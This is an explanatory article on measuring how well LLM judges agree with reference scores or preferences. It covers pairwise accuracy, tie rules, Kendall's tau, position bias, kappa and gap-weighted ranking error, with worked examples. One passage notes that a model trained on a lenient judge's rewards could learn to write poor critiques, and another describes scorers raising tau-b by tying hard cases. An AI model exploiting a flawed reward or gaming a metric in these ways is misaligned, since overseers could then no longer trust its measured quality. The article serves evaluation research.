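# Measuring how well an LLM judge agrees with reference preferences: pairwise ordering, absolute score error and confidence gaps

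## What is compared when an AI judge is checked

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of other models. It receives a task, one or more answers and usually some criteria, and it returns a score, a ranking or a choice between the answers, often with a written explanation. Some judges are general-purpose models working from a prompt, while others have had extra training for judging. Researchers turned to them for open-ended work such as essays, summaries and medical advice, which a program can't grade against an answer key. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a prewritten sample answer. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that such metrics often miss fluency, coherence and creativity. Human raters notice these qualities, but they are slow and expensive.

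An LLM judge makes mistakes, so its users need to know how far to trust it. The usual check, called meta-evaluation, compares the judge's verdicts on a sample of answers with a reference, which is a set of scores or preferences, usually from human raters, that the evaluator treats as correct. This comparison is complicated because two sets of grades can agree in more than one way.

### What judges are for

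Leaderboards are the most visible use of LLM judges. A judge grades many models' answers to the same questions, and the models are ranked by average grade or by the share of contests they win. In best-of-n selection, a system draws several answers to one prompt and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examines this use in detail. Judges also make pass/fail decisions. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge marks one by one as met or unmet. The weighted total may then have to clear a threshold.

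Judges also supply rewards for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to produce whatever earns high rewards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the common way to calculate the reward. The judge gives a true or false verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total of the positive weights.

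*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* studies LLM judges of philosophical critiques, which experts had rated from 0 to 1. One test set held 58 model-written critiques with an expert rating of 0.1 or lower. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, gave these critiques an average score of 0.72 and gave 29% of them 0.9 or more. A model trained with this judge's scores as rewards could have learned to write bad critiques. After fine-tuning on expert ratings, the judge gave none of the 58 a score of 0.9 or more. The expert ratings were necessary both to find the fault and to fix it.

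However, closer agreement with a reference does not always make a judge more useful for training. Zhang and colleagues compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, its ratings matched the reference labels less often than its true/false verdicts did in all four settings. Yet the models trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. The likely reason is that true/false verdicts often add up to the same total for several answers, and a training method that learns from differences between answers learns nothing from a tie. Verdict-by-verdict accuracy does not measure how often these ties occur.

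### A short history

In June 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They and others had already tried the practice, but this paper was the first to test it systematically against people. They collected answers from six models to 80 two-turn questions (MT-bench) and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes on the same pairs 85% of the time when ties were excluded, about as often as the humans agreed with one another, and 66% of the time when ties were included. Guessing would have produced 50% and 33% agreement, respectively.

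That same month, the research group LMSYS put a GPT-4 grade, the MT-bench score, on a public leaderboard. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed each model's score beside its result on a multiple-choice test and a rating computed from 42,000 anonymous human votes.

These figures describe models long since replaced, and the 85% is weak evidence of how well a current judge performs on a current task. MT-bench answers averaged about 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges on reports, surveys and stories averaging over 9,000 tokens and found the judges' reliability unstable across document types.

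### Scores, preferences and the reference

A pointwise judge scores each output on its own. A pairwise judge compares two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie, and a listwise judge ranks a whole set at once. Pointwise scores also imply preferences, since a judge that gives one answer 8 and another 6 has in effect preferred the first. Chen and colleagues infer preferences this way so that they can hold pointwise and pairwise judges to the same standard.

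A preference inferred from separate scores can differ from the judge's choice in a direct comparison. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may give one answer 5 and another 4, yet not choose the first when comparing them side by side. Ties are a more common difference. Landesberg ran GPT-5 both ways on 7,000 pairs of answers. Its separate scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were equal for 59.8% of the pairs, but it called a tie in only 3.9% when it compared the answers directly. Pairwise judging requires more judgments, though. Ten answers need ten pointwise judgments but make 45 pairs, and careful evaluators run each pair in both orders because many judges favour whichever answer comes first.

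References take the same two forms. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), the source of the expert ratings just described, provides reference scores. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots, provides reference preferences. Scores carry more information, since an evaluator can derive preferences from them but can't recover scores from preferences. "The first answer is better" fits a 7 against a 6 as well as a 9 against a 2. An evaluator who has only preferences can therefore check only the judge's ordering.

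The reference does not have to come from humans. Zhang and colleagues used the majority vote of three stronger models, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with those models. "Reference" also has a second meaning in this literature. In "reference-based" judging, the judge gets a sample answer or other source material to consult while it grades, but it never sees the reference used in a meta-evaluation.

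### Agreement and self-consistency

Tests of a judge's self-consistency need no reference. An evaluator can ask the judge the same question twice, swap the order of two answers, or look for cycles in which the judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test suite on this idea. For each of 650 questions, they took six answers and showed the judge all 15 possible pairs, each in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs for which the judge's preference changes with the order, and another is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a ranking without contradictions. Even the best judges they tested, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

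If a verdict flips when the answers change places, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, whatever the reference label is. Feng and colleagues also found that their measures closely tracked results on two benchmarks that have reference labels, so across a range of models, consistency is a fair sign of accuracy.

A single judge can be consistent without being accurate, because it can make the same mistake every time. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency under order swaps from 65% to 77.5% by adding worked examples to the prompt, but cautioned that this might not have made it more accurate. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but they did not agree with the humans' average score. The study describes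 this as "reliability is not validity". The humans were somewhat divided, which could explain the mismatch. That explanation is less plausible for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which tested two locally run judges on 300 responses against nine annotators whose scores were nearly identical.

Two judges can also each be consistent but disagree with each other. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with itself on repeated trials 86% of the time, but different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. When two judges reliably give opposite verdicts, they cannot both match the reference, and repeating the trials will not show which one does.

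### Three questions and their many names

A reference made of scores allows three separate questions about the judge.

Pairwise ordering is correct when the judge ranks two answers in the same order as the reference. Best-of-n selection depends almost entirely on this ordering.

One check is whether the judge's scores are accurate. An answer that deserves 7 should get something close to 7. A pass/fail gate depends on this accuracy because its threshold is a fixed number. Cooper and colleagues give another example, testing whether a model can write a very strong critique, which requires a judge's 0.9 to mean roughly what an expert's 0.9 means.

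Checking the gap means comparing the signed difference between two answers' reference scores (the reference gap) with the same difference in the judge's scores (the judge gap). A judge may put the better answer first and still score a huge difference as a trivial one. In *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, each pair contains a good conversation and a flawed one. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average judge gap was more than 4 points for gemini-3.1-pro and less than 1 for the weakest three judges. Pairwise verdicts alone would not have shown that difference. Checking whether 4 points is the correct gap requires a reference gap.

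The literature has no settled vocabulary for any of this. These are some of the names in circulation:

| Question | Plain name | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Is the order right? | pairwise accuracy | agreement (Zheng and colleagues); preference accuracy (Chen and colleagues); pairwise sign agreement (Landesberg); pairwise ranking error rate, which counts the mistakes instead (Cooper and colleagues) |
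| Is the score right? | absolute score error | mean absolute error; mean squared error; absolute calibration (*RankJudge*) |
| Is the gap right? | gap error | score gap, which looks at the judge's side only (*RankJudge*) |

The names in the first row refer to similar but not identical measures, because the papers treat ties differently. Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that authors rarely state such choices. They also found that some papers use several names for one quantity. When both judge and reference give plain yes/no verdicts, five well-known coefficients (Pearson's, Spearman's, Kendall's, phi and Matthews's) are equal, so reporting three of them provides no more evidence than reporting one. In *RankJudge*, "calibration" refers to the level of the scores, but in most statistical writing it means that stated confidence matches the actual frequency of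 being right.

### Six answers and four judges

An invented example shows how the three questions differ. Prompt P has three answers, A, B and C, and prompt Q has three, D, E and F. Each answer has a reference score from 0 to 10, and four judges have scored all six. Each judge would give the same scores if asked again.

| Prompt | Answer | Reference | Lenient | Swapper | Compressed | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
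| P | A | 7 | 10 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| P | B | 6 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| P | C | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | D | 5 | 8 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Q | E | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | F | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

Lenient scores every answer 3 points too high. Swapper reverses the order of the two close pairs, A with B and D with E. Compressed moves every score halfway toward 4. Constant gives every answer a 4.

Six answers make 15 possible pairs, but only the six pairs within a prompt count: A–B, A–C and B–C for P, and D–E, D–F and E–F for Q. Their reference gaps are 1, 5 and 4 for P, and 1, 4 and 3 for Q. Setting B against D would compare answers to different tasks, which a best-of-n system never has to do. Including such pairs can also make a judge look better than it is. In Landesberg's main experiment, with 5,000 prompts and four answers to each, 81% of the variation in the reference scores lay between prompts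 and only 19% between answers to the same prompt. A judge can give low scores wherever all the answers to a prompt are poor without being much good at telling those answers apart. The GPT-5 judge correlated respectably with the reference when all answers were pooled, but when it had to choose among the four answers to a prompt, it captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones.

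Which of the four judges is best depends on how its scores are used. Self-consistency tests can't separate them, since all four repeat themselves perfectly and preferences that come from fixed scores can't be circular. Even Constant would pass every such test. For picking the best answer to each prompt, Lenient and Compressed both choose A and D, as the reference does, while Swapper chooses B and E and Constant leaves the choice to chance. If the score served directly as a training reward, A would get 5 points more than C under the reference and Lenient, but only 2.5 more under Compressed. A gate that passes answers scoring 6 or more should let through A and B. Lenient also lets through D and E, and Compressed rejects everything. Swapper passes only A and B, as it should, even though it picked the wrong winner for both prompts.

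## Ordering two outputs correctly

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a judge puts in the same order as the reference. It applies to both pointwise and pairwise judges. The result depends heavily on how the evaluator scores ties and handles verdicts that change with the order in which the judge reads the answers.

### Pairwise accuracy

Take two answers to the same prompt, i and j, and measure each gap as the score of i minus the score of j. A pointwise judge orders the pair correctly when the reference gap and the judge gap have the same sign. A pairwise judge gives no scores, but its verdict supplies a sign directly: +1 if it picks i, −1 if it picks j and 0 if it calls a tie. Over a set of pairs,

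pairwise accuracy = (pairs with matching signs) / (all pairs).

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) use this definition in *PADMÉ*, a method for generating test pairs for judges of AI agents. The definition lets them treat LLM judges, human annotators and machine-made labels in the same way.

In the example of six answers and four judges, Lenient and Compressed order all six pairs as the reference does and score 6/6. Swapper reverses A–B and D–E and scores 4/6. Constant ties every pair and scores 3/6, with half a point for each tie, which is the same as the average score from coin tosses.

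Lenient's scores are all 3 points too high and Compressed's gaps are all half the right size, but neither fault lowers pairwise accuracy. Adding a constant to a judge's scores, multiplying them by a positive number or compressing the top of the scale doesn't change the sign of any gap, as long as higher scores stay higher. The distortion can differ between prompts, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. A judge that added 5 points to every answer to P and nothing to the answers to Q would still score 6/6. Perfect pairwise accuracy is therefore no evidence that a judge's 7 means the same as a rater's 7. The measure also counts every reversal equally, whether the two answers are 1 point apart in the reference or 5. The next section's metric changes this.

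### Four ways to score a tie

Suppose a fifth judge, Gate, returns only a pass or a fail. It passes the answers that deserve 6 or more, A and B, and fails the other four, so all its decisions are right. As a judge of pairs, though, it separates only A from C and B from C. It ties A with B, and it ties all three answers to Q. Its pairwise accuracy depends on the tie rule:

| Tie rule | Swapper | Gate | Constant |
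|---|---|---|---|
| Drop tied pairs | 4/6 (67%) | 2/2 (100%) | undefined |
| Count ties as right | 4/6 (67%) | 6/6 (100%) | 6/6 (100%) |
| Give half credit | 4/6 (67%) | 4/6 (67%) | 3/6 (50%) |
| Count ties as wrong | 4/6 (67%) | 2/6 (33%) | 0/6 (0%) |

Gate beats Swapper, equals it or loses to it, and none of its verdicts has changed.

Giving half credit for ties yields the accuracy a judge would average if it broke them by coin flip. This suits best-of-n selection, where the system has to pick one output. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) score their judges this way in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Chang and colleagues count ties as wrong, on the grounds that a judge that can't tell a good agent run from a bad one gives its user nothing to act on.

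Dropping ties measures only how often the judge is right when it picks one output over the other. Rao and Callison-Burch analyse a similar rule, in which a judge may answer "cannot assess" and the evaluator leaves those cases out. The resulting accuracy describes only the cases the judge decided, and it would carry over to the rest only if the judge abstained regardless of difficulty, which is unlikely. They recommend reporting coverage, the share of cases decided, alongside accuracy. Gate's 100% accuracy comes with 33% coverage.

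### Ties in the reference, and Kendall's tau

So far the reference has always had a winner, but human raters tie too. Suppose they had given E a 5, the same as D. A judge that ties D with E is now right, and a judge that picks either one is wrong. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed a version of pairwise accuracy that works this way and called it acc_eq. It sorts pairs into five groups:

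- R: the judge has the right order
- W: the judge has the reverse order
- J: only the judge ties
- H: only the human reference ties
- M: both tie, so the ties match

acc_eq = (R + M) / (R + W + J + H + M)

Under the revised reference, Lenient falls from 6/6 to 5/6 because it still ranks D above E. Gate rises from 2/6 to 3/6, Swapper stays at 4/6 and Constant gets 1/6.

Deutsch and colleagues were writing about machine translation, where researchers had compared automatic scores with human ones for over a decade, mostly with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so Swapper's 4/6 becomes a tau of 0.33. With ties, there are several taus. The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest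 for automatic scorers, has used at least four. Three of them are pairwise accuracy under one of the tie rules above, rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Tie rule | The same rule as a tau | Years at WMT |
|---|---|---|
| Drop tied pairs | (R − W) / (R + W) | 2013 |
| Give half credit | (R − W) / (R + W + J) | 2014–2016 |
| Count the judge's ties as wrong | (R − W − J) / (R + W + J) | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |
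| Reward only matching ties (acc_eq) | (R + M − W − J − H) / (R + W + J + H + M) | proposed in 2023 |

The first three leave out every pair that is tied in the reference. In 2021 and 2022 the workshop used tau-b, which divides R − W by the square root of (R + W + H)(R + W + J) and has no such simple interpretation.

Leaving out the reference's ties throws away a lot of data. In the 2022 English–German set, where expert translators had marked errors, 53% of pairs tied, mostly because neither translation had any errors. Leaving out ties also hides the mistake of ranking one translation above another when the reference scores them equally. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and gets six pairs wrong because it ranks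 the four equal translations. All three of the older WMT formulas give the first scorer 0.78 and the second a perfect 1.0. Tau-b gives them 0.78 and 0.77, and acc_eq gives them 0.93 and 0.60.

Tau-b can also be gamed. It is undefined when a scorer gives every translation of a source text the same score, and in practice evaluators left such texts out of the average. A scorer could therefore improve its result by giving tied scores wherever the choice was hard. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this by rounding the scores of a strong system, Metric-X, into a few buckets, which raised its average correlation by a large margin. In the actual 2022 contest, a scorer called MaTESe beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 source texts, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X scored 0.296.

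The choice of formula matters most for LLM judges, which often tie, giving both outputs the same score. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, tied on 70% of the English–German pairs, while Metric-X tied on 0.7%. Out of 18 scorers, GEMBA-GPT-4 came first by tau-b and fifteenth by the formula that counts ties as wrong.

Acc_eq has the opposite problem with scorers like Metric-X. Their scores have many decimal places and almost never coincide, so they can't match a human tie. Deutsch and colleagues address this with tie calibration. The evaluator treats any two scores closer than a threshold as a tie, and chooses the threshold that gives the highest acc_eq. With this adjustment, Metric-X came first and GEMBA-GPT-4 sixth.

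Tie calibration has two drawbacks. First, it can give the same score to judges that order close answers very differently. In the six-answer example with E at 5, a threshold of 2 turns Swapper's two reversals into ties, one of which matches the reference, so Swapper rises to 5/6. Lenient can't do better than 5/6 at any threshold, because its gap between D and E, which should tie, is the same as its gap between A and B, which shouldn't. Second, the evaluator fits the threshold to the test labels, and it may not carry over to new data. For one scorer, thresholds from 2021 and 2022 were nearly interchangeable on English–German but not on Chinese–English, where the share of human ties had risen from 23% to 41%. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) instead sets the threshold so that the judge ties about as often as the humans do, which uses only the number of ties from the human labels.

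Whether a tie is a good verdict depends on the pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as correct when two answers have the same content and differ only in how they display citations, but as lost resolution when one answer is moderately better. Most preference datasets for LLM judges have no tied labels, so they can't be used to distinguish these cases. On such data, acc_eq counts every tie from the judge as wrong.

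### How far ties move the results

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts one at a time and compared the implied preferences with GPT-4's. They report strict agreement, which counts ties as wrong, and lenient agreement, which counts them as right. On a scale of 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had 50.1% strict agreement and 92.6% lenient agreement. The smaller InternLM2.5 had 16.9% and 85.9%. The difference between the two figures is the tie rate, which was 69% for InternLM2.5.

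A finer scale reduces ties, but that isn't always an improvement. On a scale of 1 to 10, InternLM's strict agreement doubled to 34.3%, but its share of reversed pairs also more than doubled, from 14.1% to 31.9%. With half credit for ties, it would score 51% on both scales, so the extra decisions were no better than chance. Llama improved from 71% to 75% by the same calculation, though InternLM would seem to have benefited more if we looked only at strict agreement.

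Chang and colleagues' results show the same effect on more recent models. They generated 1,000 pairs of agent transcripts by instructing agents to do better or worse on a criterion such as friendliness, and had 25 models score each transcript separately. Tie rates ran from 3.4% to 56.9%, and the models that tied most had the lowest accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.946. Part of that correlation is arithmetic. If ties count as wrong, a judge that ties on half the pairs can't score above 50%. The published accuracies and tie rates are enough to work out what the other rules would have given:

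| Judge | Tie rate | Ties wrong | Half credit | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4% | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 79% | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27% | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57% | 37% | 65% | 85% |

Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a laptop, trails Claude Opus 5 by 48 points when ties count and by 3 when they are dropped. Dropping ties also moves Gemma from third place to first. This favors models that tie often, because it excludes the pairs that are hard for them. But the last column does show that Qwen3-4B seldom prefers the worse transcript, and that its main weakness on this test is failing to distinguish between the two.

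Before a language model judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could write. The evaluator normally sees only the most likely score, the mode. Wang and colleagues compared the mode with the mean of the whole distribution, which can separate two outputs that the mode ties. In their illustration, a judge's most likely score is 5 for both of two stories, but the means are 3.84 and 3.31. The mean gave higher accuracy than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges and two benchmarks.

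Ties explain nearly all of the mean's gain over the mode. On the benchmark RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean ordered 72% of those pairs correctly. Because a tie earns half credit, this should add just under 4 points, and accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. Where the modes did not tie, the mean and the mode were about equally accurate. Widening the scale from 9 points to 99 didn't help GPT-4o's mode, which tied slightly more often. Girrbach and colleagues found gains of up to 5 points from a similar probability-weighted score.

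A direct comparison can also reveal a judge's preference that equal scores hide. In Landesberg's experiment, the judge gave equal scores to 3,662 pairs in which the reference favored one answer. When the same judge compared these answers side by side, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and agreed with the reference in 78.5% of those cases. Its accuracy ranged from 66% on the smallest reference gaps to 94% on the largest.

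### Swapping the order of the answers

Comparing two answers directly introduces position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Evaluators detect it by swapping the order of the answers and checking whether the judge's preference changes.

How often this happens depends on the judge and on the pairs. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured how many more verdicts changed after a swap than after sending the same prompt again. For two judges from 2024, this excess was 37 and 21 per 100 pairs. For five judges from 2026, it was at most 6. Changes after a swap remain common in typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing text. All eight that they tested had a position bias, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order.

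Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found much more flipping in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four judges chose between summaries of the same news article, and their verdicts flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs. These rates come from the worse of two prompt layouts for some judges and the better one for others. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary stood next to the article in the prompt. The summaries were near-paraphrases of almost the same length, so the judges had little else to decide on.

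Other evidence ties flips to close calls. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had judges compare school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini made the same choice in both orders for 96% of the pairs that were furthest apart in the teachers' ranking, but for only 66% of the closest. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) checked four judges against a benchmark with known answers. A judge's first verdict was right 60% to 69% of the time when it stayed the same after the swap, but 47% to 51% of the time, no better than chance, when it flipped.

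Accuracy can be badly misleading if the better answer is always in the same position. CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, always puts the better answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order for this reason, which brings such a judge down to 50%.

Running the judge on both orders of each pair shows which verdicts flip, and the evaluator then needs a rule for scoring the flipped pairs. The choices are the same as for ties. Averaging accuracy over the two orders gives a flipped pair half credit, because one verdict is right and the other is wrong. Requiring the right answer in both orders counts the pair as wrong, and keeping only consistent verdicts drops it.

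Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, show how much accuracy depends on the way ties are counted. They asked four small open models which of two passages better answered a search query, using pairs whose passages human assessors had placed in different relevance classes. The models had to choose one, and the researchers treated contradictory choices as a tie. Accuracy was 50% to 61% when ties counted as wrong and 85% to 93% when they were excluded. For Gemma on the 2019 queries, accuracy was 50% and 89% respectively, and giving ties half credit would make it 72%.

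The models preferred the worse passage in both orders in only 4% to 10% of pairs, but gave contradictory answers across the two orders in 24% to 45%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly fail to detect a difference in quality. Similarity in quality can't fully explain this, because the models treated the best and the irrelevant passages as equal in nearly a third of such pairs. But the models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger judges may not have this problem.

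Allowing ties alone doesn't reliably make a judge's verdicts more consistent between the two orders. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option, the share of pairs with different verdicts in the two orders rose in six of eight settings. For GPT-5-mini in one layout, reversals fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but in another 26% the model called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. When the judges worked criterion by criterion, having them write an analysis of the summaries first and also allowing "Equal" cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. Compared with the original forced choice of an overall winner, this combination lowered disagreement in seven of the eight settings and raised it in the other, from 28% to 36%. Much of that consistency came from ties. The judges called a tie in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner twice in only 9% to 29%.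 A consistency figure therefore needs a coverage figure beside it, as does an accuracy figure that excludes ties.

It is better to average the judge's probabilities from both orders before deciding on a verdict. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, and 40% when A comes second. Separate verdicts would contradict each other and produce a tie. The average is 65%, which favours A because the judge preferred A more strongly in the first order than it preferred B in the second. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on RewardBench, using a small Llama model that could also call ties. Its accuracy was 56.7% with separate verdicts and 73.1% with averaging first. For typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Averaging removes position bias by construction, but it requires twice as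 many judge calls.

Evaluators often save money by reading the probabilities off the first token of the judge's reply instead of letting it finish. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs for which the judge would not have opened with a verdict. When the two outputs were swapped, 89.7% of the verdicts read from the first token flipped, against 47.5% when the judge was allowed to finish. Accuracy changed by less than a point in seven of ten conditions. The shortcut can therefore be quite wrong for measuring position bias even when it is adequate for measuring accuracy.

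### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without a trivial baseline for comparison. Deutsch and colleagues included a dummy scorer that called every pair a tie. It reached an acc_eq of 53.4% on English–German because the human scores were tied for roughly that share of pairs. The best real scorer reached 60.5%.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, subtracts this free credit:

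kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the reference would agree if each kept its own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement equals chance agreement.

For pairs without ties, kappa adds no information beyond accuracy if the better answer is listed first half the time. Chance agreement is then 50% whatever the judge does, and kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1, the same as Kendall's tau. For example, an accuracy of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70.

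Kappa is more useful for verdict labels such as "met" and "unmet", where one label may be much more common. Suppose a judge and a human each mark 90 of 100 answers as meeting a criterion, and they agree on 88 answers. By chance they would both say "met" 81% of the time and both say "unmet" 1% of the time, for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.33. If each had marked 50 answers as "met", the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. In the unbalanced case, a judge that always said "met" would agree with the human on 90 answers, more than the real judge does, but its kappa would be 0.

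When nearly all the labels are the same, a few disagreements can push kappa close to zero or below it even though accuracy is high, an effect known as the kappa paradox. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting both kappa and accuracy, along with the counts behind them. The counts are needed because neither measure shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient.

They also show that kappa is never further from zero than the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes/no labels, and that the two are equal only when judge and human say "yes" equally often (or when both are zero). Suppose a human passes 50 of 100 answers and a judge passes those 50 plus 30 more. Accuracy is 70%, phi is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40. Kappa is lower than phi because the judge passes more answers than the human does. On a yes/no scale, Yu and colleagues' small models also overrated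 far more passages (19% to 45%) than they underrated, and their kappas against the human labels were between 0.16 and 0.42.

Kappa can also handle ties with partial credit. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) gave a judge 1 point for matching an annotator's verdict, half a point when only one of them called a tie, and nothing for picking the opposite winner. It then corrected for chance, because otherwise a judge could raise its score by tying more often than the annotators. A judge that always tied would have scored 61.5% before the correction, with full credit on the 23% of items where the annotators tied and half credit on the other 77%. After the correction it would have scored 0.

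On this scale their six judges scored between 0.21 and 0.32. Judges and annotators agreed 69% to 75% of the time when both picked a winner, but ties were harder. The annotators had the same difficulty with one another, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a winner. Each annotator scored 0.30 to 0.41 against the other four, so the best judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed among themselves.

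## Weighting ordering errors by the size of the reference gap

Pairwise accuracy counts every reversal equally, so two judges can get the same result even when one makes much larger errors. Fooled, a sixth judge in the running example, gives every answer its reference score except C, a poor answer worth 2, which it scores 9. It therefore ranks C above both A and B but gets the other four pairs right. Its pairwise accuracy is 4/6, the same as Swapper's, although Swapper only reversed answers that were 1 point apart and Fooled ranked the worst answer to P as the best.

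Cooper and colleagues use the weighted pairwise ranking error, which separates the two judges. They had not seen this exact measure in earlier work. They chose it because misordering a close pair matters less and is also less certain to be a mistake, since a difference of 0.001 between two human ratings is almost all noise.

### Calculating the weighted error

Take two answers to the same prompt, i and j, where the reference scores i higher. The judge's loss on the pair is

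- 0 if the judge also scores i higher
- the reference gap if the judge scores j higher
- half the reference gap if the judge ties them.

In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a human expert rates two texts 0.45 and 0.43. A judge that prefers the second text loses 0.02, a judge that ties them loses 0.01, and a judge that prefers the first loses nothing. (Their printed formula for ties subtracts the judge's two ratings instead of the expert's. That would make every tie free, since tied ratings are equal, so the example must be the correct version.)

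The evaluator averages the losses over the pairs within each prompt, then averages the results across prompts. Every prompt counts equally, so the single pair from a prompt with two answers weighs as much as all 15 pairs together from a prompt with six. The formal definition leaves out pairs whose reference scores are tied.

For prompt P, Swapper reverses A–B, which has a gap of 1, and gets the other two pairs right, so its average loss is (1 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 1/3. For Q it reverses D–E, which also has a gap of 1, and the average loss is again 1/3. Swapper's weighted error is therefore 1/3 of a point, and its unweighted error is 1/3 of the pairs. The two numbers are equal only because both reversed pairs have a gap of exactly 1. If the scores ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, the weighted error would be 0.033 and the unweighted error would still be 1/3.

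| Judge | Reversed pairs | Tied pairs | Unweighted error (share of pairs) | Weighted error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapper | A–B, D–E | none | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Gate | none | A–B, D–E, D–F, E–F | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| Fooled | A–C, B–C | none | 1/3 | 1.50 |
| Constant | none | all six | 1/2 | 1.50 |

With half credit for ties, Swapper, Gate and Fooled have the same unweighted error, but their weighted errors differ widely. Gate loses most of its points by failing to separate F from the two better answers to Q, and Fooled does as badly as a judge that gives every answer a 4.

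Lenient and Compressed still have an error of 0. The weights come from the reference, and only the sign of the judge's own gap counts, so a judge that scored A above C by a hundredth of a point would get full credit for a 5-point reference gap. The metric also works for pairwise judges, because only the reference needs scores.

### Expert ratings of philosophical critiques

Cooper and colleagues designed the metric for their dataset of rated arguments. Each item pairs a position, which may be a single claim or a long essay, with one or more critiques of it. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Nobody has an answer key for such questions, but experts who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether a particular objection works. The first release, in September 2025, had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. Language models wrote about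 half of the critiques, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all 951.

The raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as clarity and correctness, and then give it an overall score. The overall score starts from how far the critique refutes the position. A well-written refutation scores 1, a critique that poses a significant problem scores 0.5, and one that poses no real problem scores 0. The ranking metric uses only the overall score.

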